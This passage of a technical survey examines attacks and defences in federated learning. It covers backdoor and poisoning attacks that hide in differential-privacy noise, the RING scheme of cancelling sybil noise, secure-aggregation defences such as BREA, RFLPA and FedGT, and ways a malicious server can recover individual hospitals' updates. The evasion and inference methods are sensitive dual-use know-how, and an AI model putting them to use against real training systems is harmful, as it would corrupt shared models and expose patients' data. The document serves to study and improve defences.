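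Earlier studies found that differential privacy noise made backdoors less effective, and one proved a guaranteed level of protection. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, challenge the assumption that this makes the whole system safer. They tested six defences against a backdoor on MNIST, with 20% of the endpoints malicious in each round. Attackers who skipped the noise produced a strong backdoor, but the defences could pick out their updates. Adding the same noise as everyone else weakened the backdoor but also stopped the defences from recognising it.

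### Attackers who hide in the permitted noise

An attacker can choose its noise instead of drawing it at random. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) showed that when each participant randomises its own answer, $m$ dishonest participants out of $n$ can add an error of the order of $m/(\varepsilon n)$ to many statistics. With 1% of participants dishonest and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 10%. Stronger privacy means a smaller $\varepsilon$, so it gives each dishonest participant more influence.

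One of the training methods tested in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Each endpoint replaces every parameter with one of two permitted values, chosen at random so that the average equals the original parameter. If parameters range from −1 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 1$, the two values are about −2.16 and 2.16. An honest endpoint with a parameter of 0.1 sends the high value 52% of the time, which makes its average contribution 0.1. An attacker can send the high value every time and contribute 2.16, about 22 times as much, and each of its messages is still valid. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the permitted values grow to about −20 and 20.

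A record could expose an attacker that always sent the high value. But an attacker that sent it only 60% of the time would still contribute 0.43, and after 100 rounds its count for that parameter would be less than two standard deviations above the honest count. Wang and colleagues also designed attacks that adapt to Multi-Krum and to rules that drop extreme values, and these attacks seriously damaged the shared model. The damage can be hard to undo because honest endpoints may have used up their privacy allowance in the failed run and be unable to take part in another.

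Li and colleagues designed a more coordinated attack called RING, in which malicious endpoints add noise that looks like permitted noise but cancels when the server sums their updates. In a simplified version, two sybils that each aim to push the model by $p$ choose a random vector $r$. One sends $p + r$ and the other sends $p - r$, so the total is $2p$ and the noise doesn't weaken the attack. Across three image datasets and one text dataset, RING's backdoors succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against the six defences, 1.74 times as often as the simpler attacks. Neither FoolsGold nor FLDetector was among the six. Every countermeasure that Li and colleagues tried reduced accuracy or privacy.

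Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold's filter for indicative features to counter opposing noise. Differential privacy weakens the filter because it makes honest endpoints add noise to the most important parameters too.

The earlier calculation gives an idea of how long the simplified attack could evade a record. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $d = 10{,}000$ and the same $p$ in every round, the sybils' noise is exactly opposite and the expected cosine of their records is

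$$c = \frac{T - \sigma^2 d}{T + \sigma^2 d}$$

If two sybils add noise that cancels out, the cosine between their records is −0.98 after one round and does not rise above zero until after round 100. FoolsGold, which flags high similarity, would need 107 rounds to reach three standard deviations, compared with four if the sybils had added independent noise. A server could catch the pair immediately by checking for records that point in opposite directions. Twenty sybils could split the cancelling noise among themselves, so that the expected cosine between any two was only about −0.04 after the first round, but their records would then cross FoolsGold's threshold after about nine rounds.

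## Running the defence on encrypted updates

Noise protects updates by making them less accurate, which also makes attackers harder to find. Encrypted computation avoids this problem. If the server needs the distance between two updates, the endpoints can calculate it from pieces of the updates that reveal nothing on their own. The distance is exact apart from rounding, and the server never sees either update. However, this requires heavy computation, and the distances themselves can leak information.

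### Calculating a distance from secret shares

The calculation uses Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a number as the height of a line at $x = 0$. To share an update, an endpoint draws a line with a random slope for each parameter and gives each participant the heights of these lines at a different value of $x$.

In the earlier example, A's update was (1, 0) and B's was (2, 1), so the squared distance between them is 2. Suppose A picks the slopes 3 and 1, and B picks 1 and 2. Each endpoint then holds one share of each update and calculates the squared distance between the two shares.

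| Holder | Share of A's update | Share of B's update | Squared distance between shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at $x = 1$ | (4, 1) | (3, 3) | 5 |
| B, at $x = 2$ | (7, 2) | (4, 5) | 18 |
| C, at $x = 3$ | (10, 3) | (5, 7) | 41 |

None of these answers is correct, but they all lie on the parabola $y = 5x^2 - 2x + 2$. Three points determine a parabola, so the server can calculate its value at $x = 0$, which is $3 \times 5 - 3 \times 18 + 41 = 2$.

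Dot products work the same way, and a dot product and two lengths give a cosine. To resist $T$ colluding endpoints, the protocol hides each parameter on a curve of degree $T$. Multiplying two shares, as a dot product requires, doubles the degree, so the server needs $2T + 1$ correct answers instead of $T + 1$. Adding shares does not raise the degree, so sums still need only $T + 1$.

### From distances to a complete defence

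*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) built this calculation into BREA, the first defence of its kind to need only one server. A round of BREA has five steps.

1. Each endpoint rounds its update to whole numbers and sends a share to every other endpoint. It also publishes commitments, which let the others check that all the shares lie on the same curve.
2. Each endpoint calculates the squared distance between its shares of every pair of updates and sends the answers to the server.
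3. The server recovers the true distances with Reed–Solomon decoding, an error-correcting method that tolerates some missing or false answers.
4. The server runs Multi-Krum on the distances and announces which updates it has selected.
5. Each endpoint adds up its shares of the selected updates, and the server recovers their total.

With $A$ attackers, $D$ dropouts, $T$ colluding endpoints and $m$ selected updates, the guarantees hold if the number of endpoints satisfies

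$$N \ge 2A + 1 + \max(m + 2,\ D + 2T)$$

The experiments used 40 endpoints, with 12 attackers, seven possible colluders and 13 selected updates. These settings allow for only one dropout. In a group of ten hospitals with two attackers, the server could select at most three updates, so the total would hide each update among at most two others.

When the 12 attackers sent random vectors, BREA was about as accurate on MNIST as plain averaging without attackers. But each endpoint must send a vector as long as the model to every other endpoint, and the number of pairwise distances grows with the square of the group's size.

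The commitments are a more serious problem. For each parameter $v$, an endpoint publishes $\psi^v$, where $\psi$ is a public number. The security argument by So and colleagues assumes that nobody can recover $v$ from this, which is true only when there are too many possible values to try. With the rounding in their main experiments, a parameter between −1 and 1 becomes one of 2,049 whole numbers. Anyone who receives the commitments could try every number for each parameter and read the update. Including a random number in each commitment would fix this.

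*RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) reduces the overhead in two ways. First, the server compares each endpoint's update with a single reference update, $g_0$, instead of comparing every pair of updates. It computes $g_0$ by training on its own small clean dataset, which had 200 examples in the experiments. Each endpoint scales its update to the length of $g_0$, and the server checks that the scaled update is no longer than $g_0$. The server then weights each update by the cosine between it and $g_0$, or by zero if the cosine is negative.

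Second, RFLPA packs many parameters into each curve. With 300 endpoints it packs 30, so each endpoint sends about ten model-sized vectors instead of 300. With 600 endpoints it packs 60, so each endpoint still sends about ten.

Packing creates a new leak, because the server would see a subtotal for each group of parameters rather than only the total. In an example by Mai and colleagues, the dot product of two six-parameter vectors is 6, but the server would see the subtotals 0, 15 and −9. RFLPA prevents this with an extra exchange in which endpoints share their partial results again and add them up before the server sees anything.

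Mai and colleagues measured the resources needed for one round of training an image classifier with 1.6 million parameters. They also tested RFLPA with Krum instead of the comparison with clean data, to separate the effect of packing from the effect of the simpler rule.

| | Data per endpoint, with 300 and 600 endpoints | Time per endpoint, with 100 and 400 endpoints | Server time, with 100 and 400 endpoints |
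|---|---|---|---|
| BREA | 1,910 MB and 3,814 MB | 45 and 294 minutes | 76 and 287 minutes |
| RFLPA with Krum | 80 MB and 90 MB | 14 and 76 minutes | 32 and 63 minutes |
| RFLPA | 83 MB and 83 MB | 3 and 43 minutes | 7 and 26 minutes |

Three older systems based on homomorphic encryption were far slower, taking the server between 30 hours and six and a half days per round. They also relied on two parties not colluding.

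On CIFAR-10, both designs withstood two simple attacks by 30% of the endpoints.

| | No attack | Random noise | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 76% | 13% | 59% |
| BREA | 70% | 68% | 65% |
| RFLPA | 74% | 69% | 69% |

The noise was so large that almost any defence should catch it. Under a harder attack, designed to get past Krum, RFLPA kept 70% accuracy while plain averaging fell to 11%. Against a backdoor that relied on enlarged updates, the model trained with RFLPA correctly classified 69% of the images with the trigger, compared with 19% for plain averaging.

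In these experiments, RFLPA could keep updates private even if the server colluded with 30% of the endpoints. It tolerates fewer endpoints that miscalculate on purpose. By the paper's formula, it can correct at most 29 false answers with 100 endpoints, or 19 if 20 of them have dropped out. The attackers in the accuracy tests misbehaved differently, by sending bad updates.

RFLPA's commitments contain randomness, so they don't have BREA's flaw. But in the published protocol, each endpoint chooses the secret number that its own commitments depend on, and anyone who knows that number can make a false share pass the check. To prevent this, a trusted party would have to generate the number.

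### When honest endpoints hold different data

BREA's guarantees assume that all endpoints draw their data from the same distribution, so Multi-Krum may discard the update of a hospital with unusual patients. Nearest-neighbour mixing reduces this risk by replacing each update with the sum of the updates closest to it before the server applies Krum. The mixtures of honest endpoints resemble one another more than their original updates do, and a hospital with unusual patients still contributes to its neighbours' mixtures.

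Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, designed a private version with one server. The server first obtains the pairwise distances from shares, as in BREA, and lists each endpoint's nearest neighbours. It must then obtain the sum of each group's updates without revealing the group's members to the endpoints or reading the sum itself.

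For the first part, the server uses private information retrieval, a way to query stored data that hides which items are requested. For the second, the endpoints disguise each mixture by adding a random vector that they all know and the server does not. The server splits each disguised mixture into shares and sends these back to the endpoints, which subtract the random vector. The endpoints can then calculate the distances between mixtures, and the server uses those distances to run Krum or Multi-Krum.

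The design also closes a small leak in BREA, where the server recovers the whole curve behind each distance instead of only its value at $x = 0$. The endpoints add a shared random curve that is zero at $x = 0$, which hides the rest of the original curve without changing the distance.

Egger and Bitar tested a simple MNIST classifier with 40 endpoints, ten of them malicious, and very different data at each. The table gives the best accuracy reached during training, averaged over five runs, so final accuracy could be lower. Multi-Krum without mixing stands in for BREA.

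| Attack | Krum | Krum with mixing | Multi-Krum | Multi-Krum with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | 74.0% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 86.9% |
| Fall of Empires | 23.5% | 52.2% | 45.5% | 60.0% |
| Reversed updates | 45.5% | 61.5% | 52.8% | 61.1% |
| Flipped labels | 62.1% | 89.7% | 87.1% | 89.3% |

Mixing helped Krum against every attack. It made little difference to Multi-Krum except against reversed updates and Fall of Empires, an attack designed to make the combined update point the wrong way. Even with mixing, those two attacks kept accuracy at around 60% or below.

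The paper gives no run times, but each endpoint's traffic grows with the square of the group size, while BREA's grows linearly. Egger and Bitar reduce the traffic by having endpoints send only a few measurements of how the error changes when the model's parameters shift in random directions. For a language model with 355 million parameters, each endpoint sent the equivalent of five numbers per round, though training took 20,000 rounds.

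The protocol needs more than $3b$ endpoints and more than $2(z + b)$ endpoints, where $b$ is the number of attackers and $z$ the number of colluding endpoints. In the MNIST test, up to nine endpoints could collude. No endpoint may collude with the server, because every endpoint knows the random vectors that hide the mixtures. A server that enrolled one endpoint of its own could read all the mixtures. If two mixtures differed by a single member, the server could subtract one from the other to get the exact difference between two endpoints' updates.

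### Hiding the result from the server

A server can act on the result of a check without learning it. In *Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates*, Bendoukha, Boudguiga and colleagues (2026) use homomorphic encryption to calculate a score between 0 and 1 for each update, multiply the update by its score and add up the results. The scores stay encrypted. The endpoints hold pieces of the decryption key and decrypt only the new model, so the scheme tolerates collusion between the server and some endpoints, as long as they are too few to decrypt anything.

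The scores come from a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups. Before federated training begins, the server uses separate data to generate honest updates and poisoned versions of them, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. To save time, the classifier uses only one layer of the model, condensed to 8 or 64 numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows only addition and multiplication, so a degree-32 polynomial replaces the usual yes-or-no decision.

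| Attack | Detection score (F1) | Filter time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in road-sign images | 90.3% | 6.8 seconds | 8.3 seconds |
| Reversed training on CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 6.4 seconds | 8.4 seconds |
| Flipped labels in income data | 91.5% | 24.4 seconds | 26.1 seconds |
| Shuffled labels in handwriting | 89.2% | 7.1 seconds | 9.0 seconds |

Bendoukha and colleagues measured these times on an ordinary processor. The totals are only long enough to include one run of the backdoor filter, so a server that checked 100 updates one after another would need about 11 minutes for that step. The server also needs 23 to 33 seconds to refresh an encrypted layer of the model, but it can do this while the endpoints train.

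Bendoukha and colleagues report only marginal losses in the model's usefulness and say that the filter still works when updates contain differential privacy noise. In principle, the filter does not need an honest majority, but it is trained to recognise particular attacks. An attacker who trained a similar classifier on public data could search for a poisoned update that is classified as honest.

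The published method also has a flaw in its last step. The server must divide the sum by the average score, $S$. It can't divide encrypted numbers directly, so it starts with the estimate $x_0 = 4 - 4S$ and improves it twice with

$$x_{k+1} = x_k\,(2 - S x_k)$$

The final estimate of $1/S$ is too small by a fraction $(1 - 2S)^8$. This error is under 1% when $S$ is between 0.22 and 0.78, but 17% when $S$ is 0.9. If every endpoint is honest and gets a score of 1, then $S$ is 1, the estimate is 0, and the formula reduces the new model to zero. Starting from 1 would avoid this when most endpoints are honest.

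Functional encryption offers another approach. It allows someone to create a key that reveals one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. In Cai, Han and Meng (2025), *VFEFL*, that function is a weighted sum of the endpoints' vectors. A single server trains a baseline, $W_0$, on clean data, and each endpoint calculates the weight for its own vector, $W_i$:

$$y_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{W_i \cdot W_0}{W_i \cdot W_i}\right)$$

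Because an endpoint might lie about its weight, each one attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the weight is correct. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each endpoint also supplies a piece of the decryption key, with a proof that the piece is correct.

Under this rule, an endpoint gains nothing by enlarging its update. If the baseline is (2, 0), an endpoint that sends (3, 3) gets a weight of 1/3 and contributes (1, 1). If it sends (30, 30), its weight falls to 1/30 and it still contributes (1, 1). Given the same vectors, this rule's weighted sum points in the same direction as RFLPA's, because both rules multiply a vector of fixed length by its cosine with the baseline. RFLPA's accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to how well this rule resists attacks.

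VFEFL protects updates as long as at least two endpoints are honest, but it reveals each endpoint's weight to the server. Decryption takes a lot of computation because the server has to search for a small exponent for every parameter in the model.

| | Servers | Collusion limit | What the server needs | What the server learns about endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BREA** | One | $T$ endpoints, without the server | Mostly similar data at endpoints | Distance between every pair of updates |
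| **RFLPA** | One | 30% of endpoints with the server, as tested | Small clean dataset | Similarity of each update to its own |
| **Egger and Bitar** | One | $z$ endpoints, without the server | Random numbers that endpoints share | Distances between updates and between mixtures |
| **Encrypted filter** | One | Server and too few endpoints to decrypt | Examples of likely attacks | No scores or distances |
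| **VFEFL** | One | All but two endpoints | Small clean dataset | Weight of each update |

### Proving that an update is within bounds

In a simpler use of zero-knowledge proofs, a client proves that the norm of its hidden update is within a set limit. The server learns only whether the update passes, and secure aggregation hides the rest. This check needs no record of the client's past updates, so it works even for a phone that takes part only once.

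Mai and colleagues describe two earlier systems of this kind. RoFL uses zero-knowledge proofs, while ELSA is faster but requires two servers that do not collude. Armadillo, a single-server system from 2025, guarantees that malicious endpoints can affect the total only by choosing false values within the permitted range. It completes each aggregation in three rounds of messages and removes the effect of endpoints that break the rules.

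These proofs also let the server enforce clipping under secure aggregation, where a malicious endpoint could otherwise skip it unnoticed. But a short update can still be harmful. In the earlier example, the sybils B and C sent (2, 1) and (−2, 1). With a limit of 1, they could pass by sending (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.89, 0.45), which together would still push the second parameter by 0.89, nearly as far as the honest endpoint A pushes the first. Attacks such as A Little Is Enough keep their updates within the normal range, so a limit loose enough for honest endpoints will not stop them.

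### What distances and scores reveal

BREA and the design by Egger and Bitar reveal the distance between every pair of updates. These distances fix the whole arrangement of the updates, as a table of distances between towns fixes the shape of a map. If $D_{ij}$ is the squared distance between updates $x_i$ and $x_j$, then

$$(x_i - x_1)\cdot(x_j - x_1) = \frac{D_{1i} + D_{1j} - D_{ij}}{2}$$

The server can therefore calculate every length and angle relative to the first update. For A, B and C, the squared distances are 2, 10 and 16, which give a triangle with sides of about 1.4, 3.2 and 4. The server can work out the triangle's exact shape but not its position or orientation. In general, the distances determine the updates up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift.

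This still shows which hospitals have similar patients and which one differs from the rest, and the server can follow changes from round to round. The server can also find the missing information more easily if it knows some of the updates. Suppose it runs two endpoints of its own, which send (0, 0) and (1, 0). B's squared distances from them are 5 and 2, so B's first parameter is $(5 - 2 + 1)/2 = 2$. The server can use the same two fake endpoints to find everyone else's first parameter.

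More generally, the server can choose any vector $u$, have its endpoints send zero and $u$, and calculate

$$x\cdot u = \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2 - \lVert x - u\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2}{2}$$

If $u$ is the gradient that a particular patient's record would produce, the result helps the server test whether a hospital trained on that record. Collusion between the server and endpoints is outside the scope of So and colleagues' work, but a server that can enrol fake endpoints could carry out this attack even if the cryptography worked perfectly.

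Compressing the updates makes them easier to locate. When each update has only five numbers, as in the language-model test by Egger and Bitar, six known updates are normally enough to locate all the others exactly. Without compression, locating the updates of a model with millions of parameters would take millions of known ones.

RFLPA reveals much less than BREA. With 100 endpoints, its server learns 100 similarities per round, whereas BREA's learns 4,950 distances. But RFLPA's server chooses the vector that each update is compared with. A malicious server could use a patient's gradient instead of an honest baseline and test every hospital at once, without any fake endpoints. RFLPA's security proof does not rule this out because it treats the scores as information the server may have. The server also sends the scores to all endpoints, so each one can see how unusual the others look.

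Noise could blur the scores, but Mai and colleagues warn that limiting this leak with differential privacy may reduce the model's usefulness.

### Carrying a record across rounds

The five designs judge each round separately, but some could easily support a record across rounds. RFLPA already gives the server one score per endpoint, which the server could average over time into a reputation. The encrypted filter could keep a reputation that nobody can read, because a running average needs only addition and multiplication by known numbers. The server would have to refresh the encrypted reputations occasionally, since this type of encryption allows only a limited number of multiplications.

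Alternatively, each endpoint could keep its own history and share its momentum instead of its latest gradient, as Karimireddy and colleagues propose. BREA would then compare momentum vectors, with no other change.

*Secure Stateful Aggregation* (2024) describes a way to store encrypted vectors on an untrusted server between rounds. After each round, the server adds the encrypted total for that round's group of endpoints to the store. Later it can read weighted sums of the stored totals. The method is meant to support differential privacy noise that partly cancels across rounds, which otherwise requires a trusted server.

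This record covers groups, so it can't be used to identify which endpoint sent a poisoned update. Even if the server stored each endpoint's updates separately, it could read only sums, and FoolsGold and FLDetector also need to multiply hidden values.

### What private versions of FoolsGold and FLDetector would need

The following is an analysis of how these defences could work on secret shares, not a description of existing systems.

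FoolsGold's record is a sum, so it is easy to maintain. Each endpoint keeps a share of every other endpoint's record and adds the new share to it after each round. The numbers need about 23 more bits than in BREA, because after 3,000 rounds a record could be 3,000 times as long as a single update, and its squared length could be nine million times as large.

The cosines require multiplication and division. The endpoints can calculate the dot products on their shares, and the server can recover the results as it recovers distances in BREA. For ten endpoints, the server needs 45 dot products and ten squared lengths. It can then do the division, pardoning and logit steps on these unencrypted values and publish the weights. The endpoints apply the weights to their shares of the new updates, and the server recovers the weighted sum.

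A small group needs little storage. With ten hospitals and the 7,840-parameter digit classifier, each hospital would keep 78,400 numbers, or about 0.6 megabytes at eight bytes each. Phones that take part in only one round could not store the shares, because the shares have to be available in later rounds.

Splitting the record also makes it harder to steal. An intruder at the server would find no record, and one who broke into up to $T$ hospitals would learn nothing about the other hospitals from the shares. An intruder who broke into different hospitals over several months could still collect enough shares to reconstruct the record, so the hospitals should regularly replace the shares by adding fresh shares of zero. This changes every share but leaves the record the same.

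The dot products would still leak information about the records. If the server ran one endpoint and gave it a record of (1, 0, 0, …), the dot product with any hospital's record would be the first entry of the hospital's record. With ten such endpoints, the server could read all 7,840 entries in 784 rounds. Late in training, when the records change slowly, it could recover something close to the blurred portrait that a stolen record would contain.

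The alternative is to hide the cosines and calculate the weights under encryption. But pardoning and the search for each endpoint's closest match require comparing numbers, which is slow under homomorphic encryption. A direct implementation would need more than 200 comparisons per round for ten endpoints and about 25,000 for 100 endpoints.

FLDetector is a better fit. Since its curvature estimate uses only group totals, the server and the endpoints can all calculate the same correction, $h^t = \hat H^t (w_t - w_{t-1})$. The private part is then one squared distance per endpoint:

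$$(d_i^t)^2 = \lVert g_i^{t-1} + h^t - g_i^t\rVert^2$$

Each endpoint keeps its shares of everyone's previous update, adds $h^t$, subtracts its shares of the new updates and squares the results. In the earlier one-parameter example, $h^t$ was −1. The honest endpoint's gradient went from 4 to 3, so its squared distance is $(4 - 1 - 3)^2 = 0$. The malicious endpoint's gradient went from −4 to −3, so its squared distance is $(-4 - 1 + 3)^2 = 4$. The server can compute suspicion scores from these distances and cluster the scores without encryption.

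With 100 endpoints, the server would learn 100 distances instead of the 5,050 dot products and squared lengths that FoolsGold needs. The distances would not show which hospitals resemble each other, though a sudden rise in one hospital's distance could reveal that its patients had changed. The endpoints should calculate $h^t$ themselves, because a malicious server could otherwise choose it to test a guess about their data.

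RFLPA's timings give a rough idea of how long FLDetector and FoolsGold would take on encrypted updates. FLDetector makes one comparison per endpoint, like standard RFLPA, while FoolsGold compares every pair of endpoints, like RFLPA with Krum. For 100 endpoints and 1.6 million parameters, the endpoint and server times add up to about ten minutes per round for FLDetector and 45 for FoolsGold, or 21 days and 94 days over 3,000 rounds. FoolsGold would take less time if it compared only the output layer, and both defences would take far less time for a group of ten hospitals.

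FLDetector would also lose some accuracy if the server had to use a plain average instead of the median. An average is easy to calculate on shares, but finding a median requires ranking hidden values. Mai and colleagues note that the number of exchanges existing methods need to find a median is the logarithm of the range of values, or 32 for 32-bit numbers.

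## Judging endpoints from group totals

Running secure aggregation within small groups, instead of across all the endpoints at once, takes fewer resources than running a defence on encrypted updates. The masks still hide each update, but the server can see each group's total and compare the totals. It must then work out which members caused a bad total. Groupings that help it do this can also help it recover individual updates from the totals.

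### Filtering groups instead of endpoints

Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo (2021), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering*, propose a simple version called SHARE.

1. The server divides the endpoints at random into groups of equal size.
2. Each group runs secure aggregation, so the server learns only the group's total.
3. The server applies a robust rule, such as Krum, to the totals as if each came from a single endpoint.
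4. The server can then regroup the endpoints, repeat the process with the same updates and average the results.

SHARE keeps no record and does not try to identify attackers. It discards whole groups, including their honest members. Since one attacker can spoil a group, a rule that tolerates $q_0$ attackers among individual updates is guaranteed to tolerate only $q_0/m$ when applied to groups of $m$ members.

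The table shows what this means for 60 endpoints, 12 of them malicious, if the server forms the groups at random.

| Group size | Groups | Expected groups with no attacker | Other updates hiding each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 48 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 10.1 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.2 | 11 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 59 |

Velicheti and colleagues tested SHARE with these numbers of endpoints and attackers on CIFAR-10 images, and the attackers flipped their labels. Krum and a rule that drops extreme values both worked with groups of three, but accuracy fell as the groups grew. Zeno++, which scores each total against clean data on the server, matched the accuracy of training without an attack at every group size they tried. It can work when most groups contain attackers, but the server needed a clean dataset 5% the size of the training data.

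Regrouping gives an honest endpoint another chance to be in a clean group. Velicheti and colleagues regrouped ten times per round by default, though they often found that one grouping was enough. Regrouping endangers privacy because the server receives the same update in ten different totals. With 60 endpoints in groups of three, the first grouping gives 20 equations and each later one adds at most 19, since the totals from every grouping have the same sum. Four groupings can therefore be enough to solve for all 60 updates, and ten almost certainly are. The solution is exact because the updates do not change between groupings. Velicheti and colleagues acknowledge that the server's chance of decoding an update approaches certainty as the number of regroupings rises.

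*CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) uses the same pattern in a design for quantum hardware, with groups of four or five. It redraws the groups only once per training round, so each update appears in a single total.

### Tracing blame through overlapping groups

Medical laboratories can find a few infected people without testing everyone separately. They mix samples from overlapping groups, test the mixtures and work out who is infected. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies this method, known as group testing, to federated learning.

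Suppose seven endpoints form three groups.

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Each endpoint belongs to a different combination of groups. If endpoint 5 is the only attacker, groups 1 and 3 fail and group 2 passes, a pattern that fits no other single endpoint. But if endpoints 1 and 2 both attack, groups 1 and 2 fail, just as they would if endpoint 3 were the only attacker, so the server would exclude endpoint 3, which is honest, and keep both attackers.

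FedGT also has to allow for tests that give the wrong answer. The server measures how well each group's combined model performs on 100 clean examples. It also finds the main direction in which the groups' last-layer weights differ. It clusters the groups on these two measures, passes the cluster with the best average performance and fails the rest. From the list of results, $t$, it calculates a score for each endpoint:

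$$L_i = \ln\frac{\Pr(d_i = 0 \mid t)}{\Pr(d_i = 1 \mid t)}$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if endpoint $i$ is malicious and 0 if honest, so a low score is suspicious. The calculation assumes each test is wrong 5% of the time. One version of FedGT flags every endpoint whose score is below a threshold chosen to balance missed attackers against false accusations. Another estimates the number of attackers from how many groups passed and flags that many endpoints. The server then trains without the flagged endpoints.

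The main experiments used 15 endpoints in eight groups of four, so each endpoint belonged to about two groups. With one pass-or-fail test per group, there are 256 possible combinations of results, but there are 576 possible sets of up to three attackers and 4,944 of up to five. The server therefore cannot always tell these sets apart. In the paper's simulations, the threshold version misclassified on average fewer than one endpoint when there were two attackers, about two when there were three, and four or five when there were five.

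In one experiment on CIFAR-10, attackers labelled horses as deer. Each cell in the table gives the share of horses that the final model classified as deer, followed by the model's overall accuracy. The geometric median is a robust rule that can run through secure aggregation but does not identify attackers.

| Attackers | No defence | Geometric median | FedGT, estimated number | FedGT, threshold | Attackers known in advance |
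|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7%, 81.5% | 5.4%, 81.7% | 4.8%, 81.1% | 4.4%, 80.4% | 3.4%, 81.7% |
| 3 | 17.6%, 80.1% | 11.1%, 81.0% | 4.3%, 80.8% | 4.9%, 79.0% | 3.6%, 81.1% |
| 5 | 38.4%, 78.1% | 25.2%, 79.7% | 18.6%, 79.5% | 5.3%, 76.5% | 3.7%, 80.5% |

With five attackers, the threshold version almost eliminated the attack, but overall accuracy was lower than with no defence, probably because the server also excluded honest endpoints.

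False accusations did more harm when honest endpoints' data differed from one another. In a test on skin images, five attackers labelled melanomas as harmless moles. The threshold version cut the share of melanomas classified as moles from 38.7% to 17.7%, but average accuracy across the classes fell from 60.3% to 54.9%. In a run with no attackers, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.7%. Group tests in these experiments were wrong about 20% of the time. Xhemrishi and colleagues point out that some of these errors helped the model, because a few honest endpoints had data unusual enough to harm it. An honest hospital with unusual patients would still be excluded.

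These tests also favoured the defence. For the targeted attacks, the server measured performance on the class under attack, although the paper suggests that an operator could monitor every class. A backdoor with a secret trigger would probably not show up on 100 clean examples. The server tested the groups in only one round, so an attacker who behaved well in that round would have escaped detection.

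### Sharing the blame for a bad round

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) describes FPP, a system that treats all the endpoints that train in a round as one group. It keeps a reputation, $r_i$, for each endpoint, starting at 1. Unlike the reputation systems described earlier, it never inspects individual updates.

1. The server draws a set of endpoints at random, favouring those with higher reputations. Each one reports how large the current model's error is on its own data.
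2. The server averages these reports to get $e_t$ and compares it with $e^*$, the average for the last approved model. If the error has grown by more than a factor $\gamma$, the server discards the new model and restores the old one.
3. The server changes the reputation of every endpoint that trained in the previous round.
4. The endpoints that reported the largest errors train the model next and send their updates through secure aggregation.

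The reputation rule is

$$r_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0.85\,r_i & \text{if } e_t > 1.25\,e^* \\ \min(1,\ 1.2\,r_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with the settings from the experiments. These used 12 endpoints, one of them malicious. In each round, nine endpoints evaluated the model and six trained it. The attacker sent either random noise or reversed gradients. Its reputation settled at around 0.05, while honest endpoints stayed at 0.85 or above. The model reached about 80% accuracy, as it did without an attack, whereas the attack ruined plain averaging. Assumpcao and Villas do not report how often the server discarded a good model.

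The large gap between 0.05 and 0.85 depends on the attacker attacking every time it trains. A reputation takes 18 bad rounds in a row to fall from 1 to about 0.05, and one good round cancels one bad round, since 0.85 × 1.2 is 1.02. An endpoint that attacked every other time it trained would never fall below 0.85 if its honest rounds passed, so its reputation would look like an honest endpoint's.

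A second attacker would also make the scores less reliable. Suppose the server picks the six trainers at random and every round with an attacker fails. The share of an honest endpoint's training rounds that fail would rise from 45% with one attacker to 73% with two. Under the published settings, an endpoint's reputation falls in the long run if more than about 53% of its rounds fail. Honest endpoints would therefore lose reputation too, at least until the server began to avoid the attackers. Using three trainers per round instead of six would reduce the 73% to 35%, but the total would then conceal each update among only two others.

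An attacker can also lie about the model's error. If eight of the nine evaluators report the usual value, the ninth can push the average over the limit by reporting 3.25 times that value. The server would then discard a good model and penalise everyone who had trained it. Assumpcao and Villas leave backdoors and privacy attacks to future work.

### Splitting totals into individual updates

Three endpoints are enough to show how the same groups can expose both attackers and honest participants. Suppose the server sees the totals A+B, B+C and A+C. If A is the only attacker, B+C is the only total that passes, so the server can identify A. But it can also calculate A's update:

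$$A = \frac{(A+B) + (A+C) - (B+C)}{2}$$

In round 1 of the earlier example, these totals were (3, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 2). Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives (2, 0), so A's update was (1, 0). The server can find B's and C's updates in the same way.

In general, the totals are $S = PX$, where each row of $X$ is one endpoint's update. The participation matrix $P$ has a row for each total and a column for each endpoint, with a 1 wherever that endpoint contributed. If the updates stay fixed, the server can recover all of them exactly when $P$ has full column rank, meaning no column is a linear combination of the others. This requires at least as many totals as endpoints. A single endpoint's update can be exposed with far fewer totals, because the total for A, B and C minus the total for A and B is C's update.

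Updates usually change from round to round, which blurs the answer. If the totals A+B, B+C and A+C come from rounds 1, 2 and 3, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{A_1 + A_3}{2} + \frac{B_1 - B_2}{2} + \frac{C_3 - C_2}{2}$$

This is the average of two of A's updates plus half the changes in the others' updates. The error is small if those updates barely change, as can happen late in training or if a server keeps sending out the same model. It can also be small when FPP restores an old model, because another set of endpoints then trains from the same starting point, though the endpoints' random batches would still cause some variation.

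Noise makes the answer less precise but does not prevent the calculation. With more totals than it needs, the server can use least squares:

$$\hat X = (P^\top P)^{-1}P^\top S$$

In the three-endpoint case, if each endpoint adds fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every message, the estimate of A's update has noise of $1.22\sigma$, compared with $\sigma$ from reading A's noisy update directly. The grouping therefore adds little protection.

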